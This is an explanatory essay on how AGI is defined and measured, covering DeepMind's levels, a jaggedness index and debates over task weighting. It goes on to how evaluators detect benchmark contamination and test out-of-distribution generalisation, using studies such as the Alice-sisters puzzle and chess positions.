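| The phrase that Majumdar criticises | Intellectual tasks | Any | "A human" |
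| From Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' collection | Human cognitive skills | All | The smartest humans |

"Most" normally means more than half, so a system could fail at 49% of tasks and still qualify. Whether it qualifies also depends on what is counted. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work, and a system outperforms people at six that together account for 30% of all wages. The system outperforms people at most kinds of work, but not at most work measured by pay. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" suggests weighting by economic value, but doesn't specify whether that means wages, revenue or something else.

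"Any task a human can do" is ambiguous in another way. It may mean any task that at least one human can do, so the system would need the combined abilities of every surgeon, translator and chess player, which no individual has. Or it may mean any task that a typical person can do, a standard most adults meet by definition. People can easily switch between the two meanings during an argument without noticing.

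Some definitions use economic results instead of counting tasks. METR lists one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires world economic growth of 10% a year. These are easier to check than a claim about most cognitive tasks, but poor measures of generality. A narrow product can earn billions, as the iPhone has, and a very general system could miss the profit target because its owner gave it away.

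### DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues separate performance and generality, which are combined in these definitions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. They divide performance into levels and classify each system as narrow or general. The final column of the table shows where they place some other definitions of AGI.

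| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | Definitions of AGI placed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Legg's, among others |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | OpenAI's |
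| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | |

Definitions of "AGI" therefore range from Level 1 to Level 4. This explains some disputes over whether AGI arrived in 2023 or is still to come. The two sides may agree about what the models can do but use the name for different levels.

Morris and colleagues base a general system's level on the performance it reaches on "most" tasks, though it may do much better on some. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 Emerging AGI overall because those systems were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks. That rating is now too old to be much of a guide to current models.

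In effect, the rule rates a system at the highest level it reaches on a required share of tasks, as the nine-in-ten rule did for the two invented systems. The rating can therefore depend on the required share, which Morris and colleagues decline to set, though they expect it to be "a very high percentage" and probably not 100%. If the ten faculties stood in for ten tasks, the uneven system would be Exceptional AGI at a required share of 90% but not even Competent at 91%, while the flat system would be Competent at any percentage.

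Another passage in the same paper suggests a stricter standard. Morris and colleagues write that, to show a system is not AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. The questions about parking spaces and everyday scenes that GPT-6 Astra gets wrong seem to be such tasks. Under the "most" rule, however, those failures matter only if the tasks it fails make up a large share of all the tasks.

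The standard of comparison is also higher than it looks, because the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Evaluators would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent adults. Someone with median ability in the general population would fall below the median among people who can write software or read X-rays. If the list contains enough specialised tasks, nobody alive would count as Competent at most of them. No individual would then reach Level 2, though many people treat it as the natural meaning of "human-level".

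*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades generality in several levels of its own instead of drawing a single line between narrow and general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, criticises the framework for having no settled procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks. Both decisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also builds the systems it would be rating. Even so, the framework is useful without a final threshold, because anyone who claims a system is AGI has to specify which level they mean.

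### The jaggedness index

A level describes how well a system performs but not how unevenly. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues is meant to supply the missing information. In its full version, an evaluator clips each score, measured in human standard deviations from the human average, to a range from $-C$ to $C$, where $C$ might be 3:

$$z_i' = \max\!\left(-C,\; \min\!\left(C,\; \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

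Without clipping, a task such as multiplying huge numbers, at which computers are vastly better than people, would swamp everything else. The index is the standard deviation of the clipped scores around their own mean $\bar z'$:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i' - \bar z'\right)^2}.$$

In the worked example, the mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition with 15 questions. The human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its clipped score is $(13.20 - 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99$. The visual puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, on which people average 64.2%.

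| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two scores. Part of its fall from 1.50 to 0.91 was almost inevitable, because the maximum mathematics score is 2.50 and the older model was already at 1.99. The tests themselves also produce some jaggedness, because a model with full marks on both would score 2.50 and 1.57, giving it an index of 0.47.

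The baseline for the puzzles is the general public, while the baseline for mathematics is experts. If the general public had been the baseline for mathematics too, both models would very probably have reached the limit of 3. Their indices would then be much higher, at 2.01 and 1.26, though the newer model would still be less jagged.

The index also could not serve as an AGI threshold by itself. The uneven system with nine faculties at the 99th percentile and one at the 5th has an index of 1.19, and so does a system with nine at the 5th and one at the 99th. A system that is equally bad at everything has an index of zero.

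Morris and colleagues hold that the floor of a system's general capability determines its level of AGI, and they call jaggedness a "companion metric". They point out that a system can be human-level on average and still have a very unhuman pattern of strengths. They also think a highly jagged system could transform society well before its floor "across all skills" was high enough for AGI. Taken literally, a floor across all skills is the minimum rule, which is harder to satisfy than the "most tasks" standard of the 2023 paper. Anyone applying the levels to GPT-6 Astra would have to choose between the two.

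### Whether every weighting is arbitrary

Majumdar gives a formal version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that any threshold is arbitrary. In his framework, a system is AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution that weights them, a performance measure, and a budget of resources such as time and computation. He argues that without these, the claim that a system is AGI is undefined, so neither true nor false.

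One of his theorems connects the weights to the aggregation rules. Let $s_j$ be a system's score on task $j$ and $\mu_j$ the weight of that task, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

$$\min_{\mu} \sum_j \mu_j s_j = \min_j s_j.$$

A system scores lowest when all the weight is on its worst task. Requiring it to pass under every possible weighting therefore means judging it by that task alone, which is the minimum rule. Majumdar rejects this rule as a basis for AGI because a critic could always lower the score by adding a task chosen to be hard for the system.

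Extreme weightings give different verdicts, but reasonable ones may not. If the uneven system's weak faculty has weight $w$ and the other nine share the rest, the weighted mean is $99 - 94w$. This stays above the flat system's 60 until $w$ passes 41%, and equal weights would make $w$ only 10%. People could therefore disagree a great deal about the weights and still rank the two systems the same way. In this example, the choice between a mean and a minimum matters much more than the choice of weights. Majumdar's proof that generality is relative also uses weightings that put everything on one task, which nobody would propose as a test of general ability.

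In another theorem, Majumdar claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the weights can disqualify a system as AGI if there is any task it fails. But his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks by weight, and a system currently fails on 2%. Disqualifying it would require moving about 3% of the total weight onto tasks it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only when the system is already at the limit, as with any pass mark.

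Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can certify AGI with complete reliability. The argument resembles Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Testing can still provide good evidence. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, but engineers still test sorting programs. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from a stated distribution, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that it fails on no more than 1% of that distribution.

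Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend dropping the word "intelligence" from evaluation and measuring generality directly. They think intelligence tests rely on a doubtful assumption that one underlying trait explains a model's performance. They show that models' results on ARC-AGI follow a different pattern from their results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is weak evidence, because voters may prefer an answer for its style. The argument about traits is stronger, because scores on different tasks can rise together when the tasks have overlapping demands, with no single trait behind them.

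They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks $Q$:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right],$$

where $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$. This is a weighted arithmetic mean, so the problem of choosing the weights returns as the problem of choosing $Q$. Dhar and colleagues ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, but a sample can be representative of office work, of daily life or of school exams, and these are very different things.

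They also recognise that a mean is not enough. One model may fail only on easy tasks and another only on hard ones, with the same average. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty $h$, let $\psi_M(h)$ be the model's average success at each difficulty, and measure how widely its successes are spread:

$$S_M^2 = \int_0^\infty \left(h - \bar h_M\right)^2 \psi_M(h)\, dh, \qquad \Gamma_M = \frac{1}{S_M}.$$

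Here $\bar h_M$ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. A large $\Gamma_M$ is supposed to indicate a general model, one that succeeds reliably up to some difficulty and fails beyond it. By this formula, however, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 is about 32 times *less* general than one that solves everything only up to difficulty 1, because its successes cover a wider range. The measure makes sense only for comparing models of similar overall ability. It also requires a single ranking of tasks by difficulty, which is hard to produce when a model easily solves mathematicians' problems but struggles with tasks involving parking spaces.

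These arguments give good reason for anyone who declares a system AGI to state the tasks, weights, aggregation rule and resources allowed. They don't show that all choices are equally good. An evaluator can choose weights to suit a purpose, such as predicting which jobs a system could do, and publish them before seeing the results. If the verdict changes under other reasonable weights, the profile is a borderline case and a plain yes or no would be misleading.

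### GPT-6 Astra and the proposed tests

Public claims of AGI seldom include a definition or a test. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang joined Greg Brockman in claiming that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) notes that their claims included neither. The society, which runs a research conference on AGI, responded by comparing the model with many of the tests that researchers have proposed.

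Proposed tests of AGI vary widely. They include Alan Turing's conversation test, the Imitation Game, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain by its design. Others require a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, attend a university as a student, or do people's jobs. AGI Society concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

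The comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the other proposed dimensions either. OpenAI reported results on practical benchmarks, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Averaging these into a score for generality would be a mistake, because most people might score below 41% on a very hard test and above 73% on an easy one.

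AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. Crediting Astra with the discovery would be like taking the highest score in each faculty from across a research team and giving one member the resulting profile.

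Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed an unusually explicit rule. They chose ten substantially different tasks and would count success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. His earlier list of five tasks, described by Morris and colleagues, suggests the standard he has in mind: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in any kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Few people could do all five, and a system without a body would fail the cooking task even if it did the other four well.

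A rule of eight out of ten allows for unevenness, since a system can fail two tasks completely and still pass. It would also favour the uneven invented system over the flat one if the tasks were at expert level. But ten tasks are a small sample. A system with an independent 80% chance of success on each task would pass about two times in three, and one with a 90% chance would still fail about one time in fourteen. The rule also works only if the tasks remain unfamiliar. Marcus and Brundage published theirs, so a developer could train a system on those ten kinds of task, and eight successes would be much weaker evidence that it could do an eleventh kind.

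## How to tell whether a test lies outside a model's training data

Evaluators could easily check whether a developer had trained a model on Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks if they could search its training data, but the companies behind the leading models keep that data secret. *COGITAO* (2025), a framework for studying how models combine visual operations, includes results from such models only as a reference point, because outsiders can't compare its tasks with the training data.

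Open models give some idea of what the secret data probably includes. The developers of OLMo 2 published their training data, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) summarises. Pre-training used web pages, code, academic papers, mathematics and encyclopaedias. A middle stage added instructions, questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, and selected mathematics. Post-training used curated data for supervised fine-tuning (further training on worked examples), comparisons between answers, and reinforcement learning tasks with checkable solutions. Some developers also have AI systems write new tasks. In *Autodata* (2026), an AI agent wrote 9,000 problems for reinforcement learning, which a web search would not have found beforehand. Training on them improved a model more than training on the problems the agent had started from.

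A test can also resemble the data from one stage of training but not another. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which may resemble plenty of pre-training text but none of the fine-tuning instructions. If the model fails, it may have misinterpreted the request rather than lacked the knowledge to carry it out.

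### Private items

The obvious precaution is to keep the test secret. ARC Prize published 400 training puzzles to teach the format of ARC-AGI-2, and kept back 120 "semi-private" and 120 private ones. The private puzzles should not leak, but the semi-private ones could, because they pass through AI companies' commercial interfaces during testing.

Keeping a puzzle secret can ensure that it is not in a model's training data, but the data may still contain many similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles' coloured grids as numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. Its reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Even if the model had guessed that the numbers stood for colours, matching them to ARC's ten colours at random would have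 got both right only one time in 90.

If a test's private puzzles are too similar to its public ones, a model with enough training on public material can do well on the private set even if none of it has leaked. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge overfitting and regard it as a new form of contamination. They say it is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they cannot tell whether it is deliberate or how much it has raised scores.

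The colours are strong evidence that the model knew the format, but much weaker evidence that its score was inflated, since knowing that 3 means green does not solve a puzzle. ARC Prize published the training puzzles so that test-takers could learn the format. The larger problem is that ARC-AGI-2's human testers had no prior training, so a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles is taking an easier test than they did. Such puzzles are not hard to make, and the winning team in the 2025 competition relied heavily on synthetic data. shash42 argues that developers can now optimise for a test from a description alone.

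### Items written after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of its most recent training data. A problem written after that date cannot have been in the data, provided the developer states the date accurately and does not add newer material in post-training. But a new problem may still closely resemble old ones, as olympiad problems often do. So shash42 considers even "live" benchmarks, which keep adding new questions, easy to optimise for unless the kind of question also changes unpredictably.

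Evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A sudden drop suggests that some of the older problems leaked into the training data, but the newer ones may also be harder or cover different topics. Membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, has a similar difficulty. A method may seem to work when it is only detecting differences in source or length between texts inside and outside the training data. *OLMo-Detect* controls for such differences, but it leaves out several kinds of text for lack of suitable comparisons. For one collection of academic papers, no candidate comparison texts remained after the removal of those that overlapped with the training data.

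### Controlled alterations

An evaluator can also change the names, numbers or wording of well-known problems. If a model's score falls, its success on the originals may have depended on memorised details. The changes may also have made the problems harder, so it helps to test people on both versions. Suppose a model's score falls from 90% to 70% and a human group's falls from 85% to 80%. Extra difficulty plausibly explains five points of the model's fall, and the other fifteen need another explanation.

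If a model's score does not fall when the problems are altered, the model may have a general method, or its training data may have included the altered versions. A short program can produce a million variations on a word problem, and developers have a strong incentive to write one. Altered problems are therefore better for showing that a model relies on familiar details than for showing that it doesn't.

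### Searches of open training data

If a developer has published all of a model's training data, researchers can search it for the test. This method doesn't work for most open-weight models, because their developers release the network but not all the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes building a searchable index of the pre-training data for OLMo 3, OLMo 2's successor. The data contained about 6 trillion tokens, and the index took up 52 terabytes. Building the index took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours, or seven to eight years on a single processor core.

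An index like this finds matching strings of text, so it misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched by meaning instead. They converted every item in OLMo 3's post-training data into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looked for items equivalent in content to benchmark questions. They found equivalents for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for all of those in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Such overlap can occur without cheating, because the variety of basic Python exercises is limited.

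They then trained models on such equivalents and tested them on other questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments and by 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of contamination, though the project's page, *soft contamination*, gives 13 to 19 points for realistic rates. The gains mostly did not carry over to different benchmarks of similar skills. Chollet and colleagues suspect the same effect in ARC-AGI, though here it was measured on other tests. Testing on private questions would not have revealed the effect, because the models improved on questions they had never seen.

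Exact copies may have a different effect. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, researchers pre-trained models on web text mixed with known numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Scores rose through superficial memorisation rather than generalisation. Testing such models on held-out questions should reveal the inflated scores. These models had at most 344 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so larger ones might learn more from the copies.

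### Small models trained on controlled data

Experimenters can be certain what a model has seen if they train it from scratch. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then tested it on stories with typos. Typos were new to that model, whereas a model trained on the internet has seen millions of them.

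In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues used this approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained models on strings of letters and two operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. A model given APPLE and told to rotate and then shift should write NCCYR as its intermediate step and CCYRN as its answer.

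On pairs of operations that had appeared in training, the models got everything right. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on other pairs:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate steps correct | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first test, the models did the first shift correctly but almost always got the second one wrong. In the second test, they wrote out the steps for the order they were trained on and still reached the right answer, because the two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning reproduces patterns from training but is a "mirage" outside them.

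Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a certain number of steps failed on problems with more or fewer. Inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol in the question also lowered accuracy, and insertions lowered it most. The effect of these edits is harder to interpret, because replacing the symbol for an operation can remove information that any solver would need.

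Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ be a model's average error on $n$ training examples, $R_{\text{test}}$ its expected error on the test, and $B$ the largest error possible. Let $\Delta$ measure how far the two distributions differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

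This is only an upper limit on the error. When the test consists entirely of a pair of operations that never occurs in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$. No error can exceed $B$, so the theorem is compatible with both perfect performance and total failure. The case for the mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

The experiments also allow a milder interpretation. In the first test's three training pairs, an opening "shift" was always followed by "rotate", so a model that had learned "after a shift, rotate" would fit every example. The models also learned the missing pair quickly from further training in which only about 15 of every 100,000 examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues take this as more evidence that performance depends on the training data, but it also suggests that the models were close to learning the general rule.

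### Whether small models represent large ones

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Goedecke objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason at all. He says that applying a fixed sequence of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning wrong ones. He also criticises the study for not comparing the model with people, who also rely on templates and struggle outside their own fields.

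The objection about size is now weaker. The current version of Zhao and colleagues' study, published in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and these fail in similar ways. But a large model trained only on letter puzzles still lacks a commercial model's broad training, and breadth may matter more than size. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which showed similar trends. Goedecke's point about computation still applies, so the results provide little evidence about problems that require a search for the right approach.

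Liang, Yuan and Zhou reported a much more favourable result in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (November 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on five operations such as reversing a string of symbols or removing duplicates from it. After training on three-step problems, the model solved 96% of five-step problems and 79% of nine-step ones. When trained to answer without writing out the steps, it solved only 30% of five-step problems and 5% of nine-step ones. In another experiment, they showed the model one of the operations only by itself, never in a multi-step example. The model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation.

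Pre-training is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since one of the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned was also a Qwen3. The variety of training examples probably matters, because a crude rule is less likely to fit five operations in chains of three than two operations in pairs. The form of the written steps also matters. Liang and colleagues had the model restate the current string and the remaining operations at every step. Without that record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

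*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a setting in which reinforcement learning produces a method that works on problems of any complexity if the training data includes enough simple ones. Without them, learning becomes intractable. A failure in a controlled experiment may therefore reflect the choice of training examples more than the limits of what language models in general can learn.

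Liang and colleagues gained realism but gave up control over what the model had seen, since Qwen3-4B had probably encountered reversed strings and similar exercises in pre-training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a compromise: researchers inserted planned experiments into the pre-training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained it on the first 210 billion tokens of OLMo 2's shuffled data, which left about 3.6 trillion tokens from the same distribution that the model had never seen. They could therefore test it on new text of a familiar kind, and they knew exactly what they had added. The training took 15 days on eight specialised chips, so this method is still far from the scale of the leading models.

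### Whether "out of distribution" is a useful category

Some people doubt that "out of distribution" means much for a model trained on a large part of the internet. In *podcast jeremy howard is bearish on llms*, a discussion of the AI researcher's views, one contributor grants that language models can combine features that never occurred together in training. He asks what would count as outside the distribution if every such recombination counts as inside it. Saying after a failure that the model strayed too far from its training data explains nothing unless one could have predicted the failure. He finds missing context a better predictor, because models often fail when the user has not told them enough about the problem. Another contributor, who like shash42 treats novelty as a matter of degree, replies that models can now go further from what they know than they could three years earlier.

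*OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, rejects the older practice of counting an input as new if its category was missing from the training set, on the grounds that this can't be verified for models trained on open-ended data. It instead counts an input as new if training didn't teach the model enough about the input's meaning. This criterion is closer to what users care about, but it would be circular if a wrong answer were the only sign of insufficient training, because models would then fail on out-of-distribution inputs by definition.

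Wang and colleagues keep the category "out of distribution" but define it separately for each stage of training. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data "in some specified sense", for example if its probability is below a threshold. Probability alone does not work well, as Bhatia's sliding-tile model shows. He drew its training boards at random, so a board one move from completion was as probable as any other. No probability threshold could separate the boards the model solved from those it failed to solve. The nearly finished boards were unusual only in how close they were to the solution, and someone has to think of that property before they can measure it.

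The sceptics are therefore right that the term "out of distribution" is not very informative by itself. It becomes useful when an evaluator specifies, before seeing the results, how a test is new and for which stage of training. Even then, a model will not necessarily fail a new test. Zhao et al. and Liang et al. both tested models on combinations missing from their fine-tuning data, with very different results.

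### One puzzle, judged in three respects

Here is an invented puzzle: "A baker has 7,438 rolls and packs them in trays of 46. How many matchsticks would you need to write the number of rolls left over in Roman numerals?" The baker fills 161 trays and has 32 rolls left. In Roman numerals, 32 is XXXII. Each X takes two matchsticks and each I takes one, so the answer is eight.

The question's wording is familiar, since bakers and trays are common in school exercises and matchstick numerals are common in puzzle books. A search of any large open corpus would very probably find both. The specific numbers are probably new, because there are 810,000 ways to pair a four-digit number with a two-digit one, and most pairs are unlikely to have appeared in a question about bread. However, a program could write all 810,000 questions in seconds. The combination of finding a remainder and counting matchsticks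 also seems new. If the model's training data is public, searching it by meaning could support that judgement. Otherwise, it is an educated guess.

An evaluator who wanted to know which kind of novelty caused trouble could test the parts separately:

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar numbers, one skill | 17 rolls in trays of 5: how many are left over? | 2 |
| New numbers, one skill | 7,438 rolls in trays of 46: how many are left over? | 32 |
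| The other skill alone | How many matchsticks does 32 take in Roman numerals? | 8 |
| New numbers, both skills | The whole puzzle | 8 |

One puzzle proves little, so the evaluator could write 200 of each version with different numbers. If a model gets 95% of the new remainders and 90% of the matchstick questions right, it should solve about $0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 86\%$ of the whole puzzles, provided that its errors are independent and combining the skills adds no difficulty. A score of 50% would be far too low to explain by chance, and would suggest that the model has trouble combining the skills. A score of 86% would show that the model can combine these two skills, but not that it worked out how to do so itself. If its developer had included thousands of baker-and-matchstick puzzles among the reinforcement learning tasks, the test would belong on the first rung of the ladder of novelty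 instead of the third.

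## What altered and recombined problems show

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested language models on text problems ranging from a familiar puzzle with new numbers to ones that require a new method. Most of the models are now out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra. The studies are more useful for finding out which kinds of change caused failures and whether novelty was the reason.

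### Alice's brother

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and someone asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because his sisters are Alice and her six sisters. If Alice has $M$ sisters, the answer is $M + 1$, and the number of brothers makes no difference.

The puzzle first appeared in a preprint, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), whose subtitle announced a "complete reasoning breakdown" in leading models. A peer-reviewed study followed in January 2026. In it, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used four versions of the puzzle with the same structure and difficulty:

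| Version | Alice's brothers | Alice's sisters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-4 tried each version 60 times. It was almost never right on version 3 and almost always right on version 4. With 60 attempts, sampling error is at most about 13 percentage points either way, so chance cannot explain the difference. Telling the model to think carefully and check its work did not remove the differences between versions. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other ordinary language models scored below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

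Ambiguity in the question cannot explain why a model would do well on one version and almost always fail another. The brother might have a half-sister who is not related to Alice, but that is true of all four versions. The swings also persisted when Nezhurina and colleagues wrote a version about male and female friends, which specified that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. Output limits were not the cause either, because most answers were much shorter than the maximum length.

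Control questions ruled out some simpler explanations for the failures. One kept the opening sentence but asked for the total number of girls, which is also $M + 1$. Models that failed the original puzzle did well on this question whatever the numbers, so they could add one and recognise that Alice was a girl. They had trouble seeing that Alice is one of her brother's sisters.

Some people would also forget Alice and answer six. The puzzle has the form of a trick question, although Nezhurina and colleagues expect adults, and arguably children, to find it easy. But a person who overlooks Alice would probably do so whatever the numbers were, so the swings in the models' accuracy are better evidence of a weakness peculiar to models than their low averages are.

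Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that the test has a narrow base. Its four versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters are mentioned first, so it is unclear whether the models were reacting to the numbers or the word order. Altering a problem does not always hurt performance this much. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues varied ordinary school word problems for a test called GSM-Symbolic, and Nezhurina and colleagues interpret the results as showing that GPT-4o handled the variations well.

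#### A rise and fall that leakage could explain

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, after the puzzle had become public. The model was nearly always right on the original, and on a copy in which Bob replaced Alice. It did much worse on an unpublished version with both characters, in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. (She has seven, counting Bob.)

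Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original puzzle had entered the model's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original puzzle, but it still did badly on the one with both characters. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment does not show that it does.

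#### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, but most were still erratic. The table compares some of their scores on the puzzle about friends with their scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Puzzle about friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
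| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

A score of 0.3% is too low to be explained by random slips. The correct answers are all whole numbers from 2 to 7, so guessing within that range would score much higher. The model probably made the same mistake nearly every time, perhaps by leaving Alice out.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did much better, averaging above 70% across the friends puzzle and two harder ones, and their scores varied little. Nezhurina and colleagues cannot rule out contamination for either model. They tested no models from 2026, so their results are not direct evidence about current ones. The results do support Mitchell's warning about exam scores, since one model scored above 70% on competition mathematics but almost always failed a much simpler puzzle.

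### Chess positions at three distances

Another approach is to move a task gradually away from familiar examples and see how quickly performance falls. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) did this with 1,500 chess positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. Chess suits this approach because its rules are the same in every position and public databases record which positions are common. The models received each position as a line of letters and numbers and had to name the best move.

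The positions came in three sets of 500:

- **Familiar.** Each position occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. Nearly all are well-studied openings.
- **Near.** A program played ten random legal moves for each side from the start of a game, and the researchers discarded any position that was in the database.
- **Artificial.** A program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The results obey the rules, but most could hardly arise in a real game.

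This measure of distance is only an estimate, but a plausible one, because people have written far more about common openings than about random arrangements of pieces.

The clearest result is for illegal moves. The GPT figures below are for moves written as start and end squares, and the other two rows are for moves in standard chess notation, so small differences between the companies' models mean little.

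| Model | Familiar | Near | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues ran the Gemini and Claude models in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was a month old. Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the study did not test the Gemini or Claude model with more reasoning.

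#### What "random level" means

The researchers judged each move with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. It estimated how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to a maximum of 1,000. An illegal move counted as 1,000.

The random baseline picks any legal move with equal probability. In artificial positions, none of the three GPT models beat this baseline when they used little or no reasoning, even when only their legal moves counted. But in familiar positions, GPT-5's legal moves lost about a quarter as much as random ones.

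When illegal moves are included, these models did worse than random play in almost every set. However, the random player had an advantage because it chose from a list of legal moves, while the models had to work out which moves were legal.

#### What more reasoning bought

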